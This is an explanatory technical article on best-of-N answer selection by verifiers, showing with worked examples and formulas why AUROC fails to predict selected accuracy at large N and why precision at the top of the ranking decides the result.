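# Precision at the top of the ranking versus AUROC when a verifier picks one answer from many

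## What is best-of-N selection, and what does it require of a verifier?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes N separate answers, or candidates, to the same problem. A scoring program, called the verifier, rates each candidate, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for models that score text, treats the method as inference-time scaling, meaning that it uses extra computing power when answering.

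Base accuracy, π, is the probability that a single candidate answer to a given problem is correct. Selected accuracy is the probability that the answer best-of-N returns for that problem is correct. Best-of-N is worth the extra computation when selected accuracy is well above base accuracy.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, describes an early version of best-of-N selection. It introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school-level word problems. The researchers trained a verifier, sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size, though accuracy began to fall when they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem.

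One of their problems runs roughly like this. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? (Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.) To run best-of-5 on it, give the generator the problem five times. Because the generator picks its words partly at random, the five solutions differ. The verifier then reads the problem together with one solution at a time and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the results are these:

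| Candidate | Working | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 dozen is 48; 48 ÷ 16 | 3 | no | 0.92 |
| B | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | yes | 0.85 |
| C | 8 dozen is 96; 96 ÷ 16 | 6 | yes | 0.70 |
| D | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen, or 72; 72 ÷ 16 | 4.5 | no | 0.40 |
| E | 8 ÷ 16 | 0.5 | no | 0.15 |

Best-of-5 returns A, so the user reads that everyone gets 3 cookies, even though two of the five candidates were right. The outcome would be the same if A had scored 0.86 instead of 0.92, because only the order of the scores matters.

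### Kinds of verifier, and where the labels come from

The names for verifiers overlap, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a useful guide. An outcome reward model is trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect and predicts whether a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, and a rule such as taking the mean or the minimum combines the scores into one number. A value model estimates the reward still to come from a partial answer. When the only reward is a right-or-wrong verdict at the end, this amounts to the chance of finishing correctly. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. Unit tests run a candidate program on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

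The boundaries between types of verifier are loose. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every word fragment. The textbook counts it as the origin of the outcome reward model, but Cobbe and colleagues describe it as a value function. Many experiments also use general reward models, which learn from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Their scores reflect other qualities besides correctness.

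Prompted judges tend to give many candidates the same whole-number grade, and best-of-N then has to choose at random among those tied for the top grade. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found ties in 26.7% of comparisons when a judge graded attempts at command-line tasks. They eliminated the ties by averaging over all the grades the judge might have given, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

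Training or evaluating a verifier also requires knowing which candidates are correct. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming, it can run hidden tests. Written proofs need expert graders. Labels for single steps come from human annotators, or from restarting the generator at that step and seeing how often it reaches a correct answer.

None of these labels is perfect. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. Reference answers can also be wrong. The researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, and one of the three examples printed in their paper seems to be such a case. Tina has 36 sodas; three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds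 another 3 to the total drunk and gets 11, so a verifier that ranked the answer 14 first would be marked wrong.

### Two ways to fail

Best-of-N can fail because none of the N candidates is correct, and no verifier can prevent that. It can also fail because the verifier ranks a wrong candidate above every correct one, as happened with Beth's cookies.

The first failure has a simple formula. If the candidates are independent draws, each is wrong with probability 1 − π, so all N are wrong with probability (1 − π)^N. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

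pass@N = 1 − (1 − π)^N.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) and others also call pass@N "coverage". If each candidate has a 5% chance of being correct (π = 0.05), one candidate gives a 5% chance of including a correct answer, ten give 40%, and a hundred give 99.4%. Large N is attractive because even a model that nearly always fails on a single attempt will nearly always write a correct answer given enough attempts. But pass@N is the selected accuracy under a perfect verifier, and only an upper bound for any other verifier.

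*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the gap to that ceiling on GSM8K with a small generator of about one billion parameters. A single candidate was correct 20.9% of the time. Choosing from 32 candidates with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, equal to pass@32. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no verifier, reached 45.5%. Randomly flipping 10% of the perfect verifier's verdicts lowered its accuracy to 53.1%.

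The formula holds for one problem at a time. Putting the average base accuracy of 0.209 into it would give a pass@32 above 99.9%, while the measured value is 77.2%. The estimate is too high because π varies between problems, and this generator almost never solves some of them.

Kwok and colleagues report enough to distinguish the two failures in a more recent setting. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, they sampled five attempts per task from GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, they took one attempt per issue from each of three models. In both cases, a prompted judge chose among the attempts.

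| Share of tasks | Terminal-Bench V2 (N = 5) | SWE-bench Verified (N = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by a single attempt, on average | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Solved with perfect selection | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Solved with the judge's selection | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| No correct candidate | 7.9% | 15.6% |
| Correct candidate present, wrong one chosen | 5.6% | 6.2% |

The last two rows are calculated by subtraction. On Terminal-Bench, the judge gained 3.4 of the 9.0 points that perfect selection would have added, and on SWE-bench it gained 2.1 of 8.3. At these small values of N, having no correct candidate is still a bigger problem than picking the wrong one. Sampling more candidates makes this less common, so the outcome depends on the verifier in more tasks.

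### Threshold, ROC curve and AUROC

The usual measures of a verifier start from a threshold. Pick a score and accept every candidate that reaches it. The true positive rate, T, is the share of correct candidates that get in. The false positive rate, F, is the share of wrong candidates that get in. Precision is the share of the accepted candidates that are correct, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive it from the other two with Bayes' rule:

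precision = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

Precision depends on π, so it varies with the problem as well as the verifier. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, precision is 0.90 when half of all candidates are correct, but only 0.32 when one in twenty is. People want a large N for hard problems, where the same error rates give the lowest precision.

For the five cookie answers, with two correct and three wrong, the numbers are:

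| Threshold | Accepted | T | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | A, B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | A, B, C | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | all | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots T against F for every threshold, from strictest to loosest. Here it starts at the origin and moves right to F = 1/3 because the top candidate is wrong. It then rises to T = 1 as the threshold admits the two correct answers, and moves right to F = 1 as it admits the remaining wrong ones. The curve covers the candidates in order of score, from the highest at the bottom left to the lowest at the top right.

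AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the height is 0 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/3. AUROC is also the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, which is easier to reason about. Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. B and C each beat D and E but lose to A, so the correct answer wins in four of the six pairs. A verifier that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one gets 1.

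So A's place at the top costs this verifier two comparisons out of six in AUROC. In best-of-5 it costs the whole answer.

AUROC also depends on which pairs it counts. If a researcher pools candidates from many problems, it includes comparisons between a correct answer to an easy problem and a wrong answer to a hard one. A verifier can rank many of these pairs correctly just by telling easy problems from hard ones, but best-of-N never compares answers to different problems. Within-problem AUROC, also called rank accuracy or pairwise accuracy, counts only pairs of candidates for the same problem. Kwok and colleagues use pairwise accuracy, and their judge scored the successful attempt above the failed one in up to 78.3% of pairs.

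### Where large N is in use

Programming contests have the largest candidate counts. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepMind's AlphaCode generated about 100,000 programs per problem and AlphaCode 2 up to a million. For the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Samadi and colleagues used at most 5,000 candidates, which scored 447 points on the 2025 problems, enough for a gold medal, compared with 332 points for 50 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, so did the gap between their score and the best score available among the candidates.

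Better generators have since reduced the number of candidates needed, but it is still large. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) needed at most 2,000 generations for gold on the same problems. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, generate up to 200 candidates per round for five rounds and submit ten from each. A version of their system adapted for IOI 2026 scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run, above the best human contestant's 498.27. These contests are easier than strict best-of-N because the rules allow 50 submissions per problem and count the best results.

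A contestant in a mathematics olympiad submits one proof per problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes a system that wrote 384 first-round proofs for each problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and collected 16 verifier judgments on every proof. After further rounds of revision where needed, it graded up to three finalists 48 times each and submitted the one with the highest mean grade. It won gold with 30 points out of 42. On Problems 3 and 6, the verifiers gave credit to proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders. The system probably had no full solution to select for either problem, since running the search past the deadline produced only a partial proof of Problem 6 and nothing better for Problem 3.

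Verifiers also filter training data. The pipeline usually keeps every candidate that passes, so the fraction of kept answers that are correct is the verifier's precision, and the next model trains on any wrong answers that pass. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling several responses per prompt and keeping only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. For *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks under three agent programs, and the 40,820 runs that passed all their unit tests went into training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 545,431 mathematical solutions that a language-model judge had matched to reference answers. These pipelines sample a modest number of candidates per problem (the Nemotron team drew 4 for each science problem, or 16 for the harder ones), but the verifier judges a very large number in total.

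People usually choose a verifier for best-of-N by a single average score. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), for instance, took its general reward models from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, object that such scores average over candidates that best-of-N rarely returns when N is large, and that a defect confined to the top percentile can decide the result while barely changing the average. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which uses a verifier with seven score levels, similarly concludes that AUROC alone is not enough to predict how accuracy changes as N grows.

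## How can two verifiers with the same AUROC select so differently?

Take the smallest case, two candidates for one problem. With probability π² both are correct, and best-of-2 cannot go wrong. If both are wrong, it cannot go right. That leaves the cases with one correct and one wrong candidate, which have probability 2π(1 − π). Here the selection succeeds when the correct candidate has the higher score, and the probability of that is the AUROC for this problem. So

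selected accuracy at N = 2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) · AUROC.

The formula also covers ties, since a random pick between the two is right half the time. Subtracting π gives the gain from the second candidate, π(1 − π)(2 · AUROC − 1), which Dorner and colleagues also derive. This gain is zero for a random verifier and π(1 − π) for a perfect one, which is at most 25 percentage points, at π = 0.5.

AUROC is the right measure for choosing between two candidates. Two verifiers with the same AUROC on a problem do equally well at this choice, wherever in the ranking they make their mistakes.

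With three candidates this stops being true, because a lone correct answer may have to beat two wrong ones. Suppose two verifiers both have an AUROC of 0.8. The first ranks 80% of correct answers above every wrong answer and the other 20% below them all. A random correct answer then beats two wrong ones 80% of the time, and beats 99 just as often. The second ranks 20% of wrong answers above every correct answer and the rest below them all. A random correct answer now beats two wrong ones 64% of the time (0.8²) and almost never beats 99. Underrating a correct answer does little harm if the generator writes another one that ranks highly, but a single overrated wrong answer outranks every correct one, and a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include one.

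### Three verifiers

The effect does not need anything as crude as 20% of wrong answers at the top. Let half of all candidates be correct (π = 0.5) and compare three verifiers:

- Verifier 1 puts 60% of the correct answers above every wrong one and orders the rest at random.
- Verifier 2 puts 2% of the wrong answers above everything else, then 63.3% of the correct ones, then the rest at random.
- Verifier 3 puts the same 2% of wrong answers first, then all the correct ones, then the remaining wrong ones.

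Verifier 1 has an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because 60% of correct answers score above every wrong answer and the rest score above half of them. Under Verifier 2, no correct answer scores above the top 2% of wrong answers. Among the other 98%, 63.3% of correct answers score above every wrong answer and the rest score above half, so the AUROC is 0.98 × (0.633 + 0.367 × 0.5) = 0.80. Verifier 3 scores every correct answer below the top 2% of wrong answers and above all the others, so its AUROC is 0.98.

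Calculating selected accuracy requires converting these percentages into shares of all candidates. Half the candidates are wrong, so 2% of the wrong answers is 1% of all candidates.

| | Top block | Next block | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 30%, all correct | none | 70%: 20 points correct, 50 wrong |
| Verifier 2 | 1%, all wrong | 31.6%, all correct | 67.4%: 18.4 points correct, 49 wrong |
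| Verifier 3 | 1%, all wrong | 50%, all correct | 49%, all wrong |

Verifier 1 can fail only if all N candidates come from the remainder, which has probability 0.7^N. The order there is random, so the highest-scoring candidate is wrong with probability 50/70. Selected accuracy is therefore

1 − (5/7) · 0.7^N.

Verifier 2 needs all N candidates to avoid the top 1%, and the chance of that is 0.99^N. From this, subtract the cases where all N land in the remainder and a wrong one comes out on top. These have probability 0.6737^N × (0.49/0.6737), which leaves

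0.99^N − 0.49 · 0.6737^(N−1).

Verifier 3 also needs to avoid the top 1%, and it then fails only if every candidate comes from the bottom 49%:

0.99^N − 0.49^N.

Dorner and colleagues' general formula, an integral over the ROC curve, gives the same three expressions.

| | AUROC | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Verifier 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
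| Verifier 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Verifiers 1 and 2 tie at N = 2, as the identity requires. At N = 100, one is nearly perfect and the other is worse than taking a single candidate. About 63% of the time, 100 draws include at least one member of the bad 1%, and the worse verifier then always picks such a candidate.

Verifier 3 is more worrying, because anyone choosing by AUROC would choose it. It does better than Verifier 1 up to N = 6 and worse from N = 7 onwards. By N = 100 it does no better than Verifier 2, despite ordering the other 99% of candidates almost perfectly.

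The defect barely lowers AUROC because AUROC counts every pair of correct and wrong answers equally. Moving 2% of the wrong answers to the top can reverse the order of at most 2% of the pairs. Gui and colleagues object to average scores because, more generally, a change confined to the top fraction δ of candidates shifts average ranking metrics only by an amount of order δ. On the real benchmark data they tested, though, the cases where the top of the ranking was bad also had low rank accuracy, so a verifier as lopsided as Verifier 3 may be uncommon.

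Milder versions of this occur in practice. Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions to one GSM8K problem from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and had several other models score them. The accuracy of the selected answers was almost identical across verifiers up to N = 3, but differed at larger N. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same with few samples but noticeably differently with more.

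### Knowing which problems are easy

Everything so far used within-problem AUROC. Many published figures are instead pooled over problems, and the two measures can differ widely. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the answers to the easy question are correct, and one of the answers to the hard question is. A scorer gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90, but it cannot distinguish between answers to the same question.

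We can compare it with a second scorer that ranks the answers to each question perfectly but gives higher scores on the hard question.

| | Difficulty scorer | Answer ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question: score if correct / if wrong | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Hard question: score if correct / if wrong | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Within-problem AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy when choosing from all ten answers | 50% | 100% |

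The difficulty scorer picks at random, so it matches the base accuracies of 90% on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. More candidates would not change that. The answer ranker is right every time, even though its pooled AUROC is far below chance. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this kind of reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds inside every group flips when the groups are merged.

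*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the issue as a proposition. If a verifier's score depends only on the generator's chance of solving the problem, and rises with that chance, it has the highest between-problem AUROC of any score based only on the problem. But all candidates for one problem get the same score, so choosing the highest means choosing at random. In ordinary best-of-N, where all candidates come from the same generator, the expected gain is zero.

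Their experiment came close to this extreme. The generator was a small model that reasons in hidden states instead of text, and the verifiers had to choose between its normal continuation and up to 16 versions with added noise. The verifiers' AUROC across problems was 0.82 to 0.86, but among continuations of the same problem, their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the true chance of success. Without selection, the model solved 42.3% of 300 problems, and the best of 90 search configurations did 0.9 points worse, which is within the margin of error. Pass@16 was 53.3%, meaning that at least one of 16 candidates was correct on that share of problems. Training a verifier specifically to rank continuations of the same problem did not close the gap.

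The same proposition shows that if a verifier estimates every candidate's chance of success to within ε, the candidate it selects has a chance of success at most 2ε below the best candidate's. The verifier can overrate the candidate it selects by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small compared with the differences in chance of success between candidates for the same problem.

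How much of a pooled AUROC comes from pairs within a problem? Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it as

pooled AUROC = λ · (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) · (between-problem AUROC),

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. If every problem has the same number of candidates, λ is at most one divided by the number of problems. With 500 problems that is 0.2%, so raising within-problem AUROC from chance to perfect would add at most 0.001 to the pooled figure if the other pairs stayed as they were. With a single candidate per problem, λ is zero and the pooled figure contains no information about selection at all.

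*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a λ of about 0.07% in a set of software agent attempts, ten at each of 500 coding tasks. On a different set, with 80,036 attempts, a predictor that used only how often each agent model failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but its AUROC within a task was exactly 0.500.

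Bulut tested how well a published kind of result holds up when solutions are compared only within the same problem. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, used the first four word fragments of a mathematics solution to predict whether it would be correct. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong solutions to compare. Bulut also scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions without reading them, using only the share of other solutions to the same problem that were correct, and got an AUROC of 0.873.

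The gap between pooled and within-problem AUROC is smaller in some settings, but it is still large enough to matter for selection. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested predictors that judge whether a program is correct without running it, on programs in a language they had not been trained on. Pooled AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and within-problem AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64. With π = 0.5, the N = 2 identity gives a selected accuracy of 65.5% for the top of the pooled range and 57% for the top of the within-problem range. Without the change of language, trained predictors for one of the two models reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems. Verifiers of this type can therefore learn to rank answers, but these lost that ability when the language changed.

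Even within-problem AUROC can be averaged across problems in different ways. Zhou and colleagues weight every problem equally, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each problem by its number of correct–wrong pairs. The pair-weighted average is appropriate for best-of-2 because the gain on each problem is proportional to π(1 − π), as is the expected number of correct–wrong pairs when every problem has the same number of candidates.

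### What AUROC is good for

AUROC has real advantages. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, lists several before attacking it: it is a single number, it requires no threshold or other setting, and two researchers with the same data will get the same result. Unlike precision, it also does not depend on base accuracy: if a generator writes twice as many wrong answers of the same kind, the ROC curve stays where it was. (A different generator may make different kinds of mistakes, and then AUROC can change.)

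AUROC is also stable on small samples because it uses every pair of correct and wrong candidates. Suppose a verifier scores candidates at random on 100 problems, each with 50 correct and 50 wrong candidates. The standard deviation of within-problem AUROC is about 0.006 by the formula Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use. The share of problems where the top-scoring candidate is correct has a standard deviation of 0.05, more than eight times as large.

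Hand's main objection is to AUROC as a measure of classification, where someone sets a threshold and weighs the seriousness of accepting a wrong item against that of rejecting a correct one. The best threshold depends on the ratio between the two. If nobody knows the ratio, one can average the loss over many possible ratios. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to such an average, but the weight on each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two classifiers by AUROC therefore means using different assumptions for each about how serious the same errors are. Hand likened this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

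Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem Hand raised comes from assuming that people always set the best threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and all cost ratios are equally likely, expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, with the same weights for every classifier. They also note that his objection doesn't apply to the pairwise interpretation of AUROC. Best-of-N relies on that interpretation and sets no threshold, so Hand's cost argument has little force here.

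An older weakness of AUROC, which Hand mentions only in passing, matters more. When two ROC curves cross, the one with the larger area can be worse in the region people will use. Verifier 1's curve is higher only at false positive rates below 2%, and Verifier 2's is at least as high everywhere else, but that early lead is enough for Verifier 1 to win by 63 points at N = 100.

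## Which part of the ranking decides the result at a given N?

The candidates the generator might write for one problem can be ranked from lowest score to highest. A candidate's position in the ranking, u, is the fraction of candidates that score lower, so 90% score lower than a candidate at u = 0.9. The accuracy-by-rank curve, Q(u), is the probability that a candidate at position u is correct. Under Verifier 3 from the previous section, the bottom 49% of candidates are all wrong, the next 50% are all correct and the top 1% are all wrong, so Q is 0 up to u = 0.49, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that.

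The average of Q is π for every verifier, because reordering the candidates does not change how many of them are correct. Verifiers differ only in where they rank the correct answers, and N determines which positions in the ranking matter.

### Counting by rank

Draw N candidates. Each is equally likely to land anywhere in the line. A candidate at position u wins if the other N − 1 all land below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N could be the winner, so the winner's position has density N·u^(N−1), and a winner at u is correct with probability Q(u). Adding up over all positions gives

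selected accuracy = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues prove this identity but don't claim it as new. They credit the set-up to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the paper they cite, replaces every score with its position in the ranking. At N = 1 the weight is the same everywhere and the integral equals π. For Verifier 3 the integral is 0.99^N − 0.49^N, the expression found earlier by counting cases.

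The winner lies below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Setting that to one half gives the winner's median position, 2^(−1/N).

| N | Winner's median position | Chance that the winner is in the top 10% | In the top 1% | In the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.993 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

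For large N, the selected answer comes from the top 1/N of the ranking about 63% of the time and from the top 3/N about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the accuracy of best-of-100 is about the share of correct answers in the top one or two percent of the ranking.

AUROC and π together determine the result at N = 2. The weight is then 2u, so a candidate in the middle of the ranking counts half as much as one at the top. At N = 100, the middle candidate counts less than the top one by a factor of more than 10^29.

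### Counting by ROC curve

The second formula counts failures. For a threshold with false positive rate F, let ψ(F) be the share of all candidates that score below it:

ψ(F) = (1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F)).

The first term covers the wrong candidates below the threshold and the second the correct ones.

Now pick any one of the N candidates. It is wrong with probability 1 − π. If it is wrong, the share F of wrong answers that score above it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F and multiplying by N, since any candidate could be the wrong winner, gives the chance of failure. Hence

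selected accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

Dorner and colleagues reach this result by a longer route. They fix the number of correct and wrong candidates, work out how often the best correct one beats the best wrong one, and then average over how many of the N are correct. The inspiration was a blog post by Scherlis (2021), *A Generalization of ROC AUC for Binary Classifiers*, which replaces AUROC's one-against-one comparison with one item against several of the other class. Scherlis was working on a filter that had to catch nearly every text describing an injury, even at the cost of discarding a lot of harmless text. (Ordinary AUROC turned out to be good enough for that project.)

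The two formulas agree because u and F both label the same threshold, with u = ψ(F). The wrong candidates in a thin slice of the ranking make up (1 − Q(u))du of all candidates. They are also a share dF of all wrong candidates, which is (1 − π)dF of all candidates. Substituting (1 − Q(u))du for (1 − π)dF turns the failure integral into ∫(1 − Q(u))·N·u^(N−1)du, which is 1 minus the integral by rank.

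Counting the slice's correct candidates in the same way gives Q(u)du = π dT. Dividing this by the expression for the wrong ones leaves a useful relation:

Q / (1 − Q) = T′(F) · π / (1 − π).

The odds that a candidate at a given position in the ranking is correct are the base odds multiplied by the slope of the ROC curve at that point. A slope of 1 means that the score carries no information about correctness, and a slope of 50 means that correct answers are 50 times as likely as wrong ones to get that score.

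The ROC formula also shows why AUROC is enough to determine the result at N = 2 but not at larger N. At N = 2 the exponent is 1, so the integral depends on T only through the area under the curve. At N = 100 the exponent is 99, and ψ^99 is negligible unless ψ is close to 1, which happens only near the origin of the ROC curve. For a perfect verifier, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to pass@N.

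The rank formula also holds over a whole set of problems if Q is the average of the problems' own curves, because the weight N·u^(N−1) is the same for every problem. The ROC formula holds only for one problem at a time. Using pooled values of π and T in it would give wrong results for the same reason that the average π overstated pass@32 on GSM8K.

### Rescaling the scores

Neither formula contains the scores themselves. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores keeps a problem's candidates in the same order, so best-of-N returns the same answer.

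This includes temperature scaling, a standard way to turn overconfident scores into realistic probabilities. It takes the logarithm of the odds, divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The rescaling doesn't change which answers are selected, but it may greatly reduce the squared error between score and correctness, which an earlier theoretical bound on best-of-N relies on, according to Dorner and colleagues.

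The rescaling can differ between problems. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, the answer ranker picked the right answer every time but had a pooled AUROC of 0.19. Subtracting 2 from all its scores on the hard question raises the pooled AUROC to 1.00 without changing any of its choices.

There are limits to this invariance:

- The rescaling has to come after any averaging. Suppose a process reward model gives one solution step scores of 0.99 and 0.50, and another 0.80 and 0.75. The second has the higher mean, but if log-odds replace the probabilities before averaging, the first does.
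- It must not create ties. Rounding 0.996 and 0.999 to 1.00 turns a choice into a coin flip.
- It applies only to methods that return the top-ranked candidate. Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with odds that grow exponentially with its score, and there the temperature matters.

### The value of one more candidate

Suppose N candidates are already in and one more arrives. It changes the outcome only if it beats the current best. For any position u, the chance that the current best lies below u and the newcomer above it is u^N(1 − u). If Q steps up at u, crossing that point gains the size of the step, and if Q steps down, it loses as much. Adding up all the changes in Q, written dQ, gives the formula in Gui and colleagues:

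gain from one more candidate = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor u^N(1 − u) is small for low u, because the best of the first N candidates almost certainly ranks above u already, and small for u near 1, because the next candidate rarely ranks that high. It peaks at u = N/(N + 1), which is 0.50 for the second candidate, 0.91 for the eleventh and 0.99 for the 101st.

Even at its peak, the factor is only about 1/(2.7N). If Q jumped from 0 to 1 exactly at the peak for N = 100, the 101st candidate would add 0.37 percentage points.

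For Verifier 3, Q steps up by 1 at 0.49 and down by 1 at 0.99, so adding one candidate to N changes the result by 0.51 · 0.49^N − 0.01 · 0.99^N. The second candidate adds 24 points and the sixth adds half a point. The seventh subtracts a quarter of a point, because the gain from the step at 0.49 is by then smaller than the loss from the step at 0.99.

Gui and colleagues use the peak of the factor to guess where a ranking deteriorates. If accuracy is highest at some N, they look for a turn in Q near N/(N + 1). This works well for the three smooth error distributions they check, where the rule predicts the best N to be 4, 11 and 26, and exact calculation gives 5, 11 and 22 to 24. It fails for Verifier 3, where a turn at 0.99 should put the best N at 99 but the actual best is 6. The rule seems reliable only when Q changes gradually.

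### When a defect becomes visible

How large must N be before a flaw at the top makes a real difference? Take two verifiers whose Q curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of the line. Their results can differ only if the winner comes from that fraction, so

difference in selected accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ.

The last three columns of the table above therefore also show the largest loss in selected accuracy that a defect of each size can cause. If the top 0.1% is entirely wrong instead of entirely correct, that lowers accuracy by 1 point at N = 10, 10 points at N = 100 and 63 points at N = 1,000. The loss is small while N is far below 1/δ and nearly complete once N is several times 1/δ. Dorner and colleagues have a matching bound in ROC terms. Changing the curve only at false positive rates up to δ changes selected accuracy by at most about (1 − π)Nδ.

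Gui and colleagues prove the same bound for a verifier that gives each candidate a corrupted score with some small probability, so the defect need not be a fixed group of bad answers. Selection is unaffected if none of the N candidates receives a corrupted score. Halving this probability doubles the N at which corrupted scores start to matter, but it does not limit the harm they can do at larger N.

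### The limit for very large N

As N grows, the winner's position approaches 1, and selected accuracy approaches the height of Q at its top end. The ROC curve gives the same limit in terms of its slope at the origin. Suppose the curve starts from T = 0 with slope T′(0). For small F,

ψ(F) ≈ 1 − (T′(0)π + 1 − π) · F.

Raised to a large power, this becomes an exponential that dies away quickly, and its integral is about 1 / [N(T′(0)π + 1 − π)]. The N in the formula cancels, leaving

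selected accuracy → 1 − (1 − π) / (T′(0)π + 1 − π) = T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π).

This limit is also the precision at the strictest possible threshold. Rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until a candidate passes a threshold, has the same limit.

The three verifiers from the previous section fall into two special cases. Verifier 1 ranks 60% of correct answers above every wrong one, so its curve starts at T = 0.6 instead of 0, and its limit is 1. Verifiers 2 and 3 have wrong answers at the top, so their curves have slope 0 at the origin, and their limits are 0.

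Base accuracy has a large effect on the limit:

| Base accuracy π | Limit with a slope of 50 | Slope needed for a limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 891 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 8,991 |

A verifier with this slope of 50 is nearly always right on a problem the generator solves half the time, but wrong two times out of three on a problem the generator solves once in a hundred tries. With a thousand candidates at π = 0.01, coverage is close to 1 because the candidates almost always include a correct answer, but the verifier still usually picks a wrong one.

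(Going from 1% to 34% is still a big improvement.)

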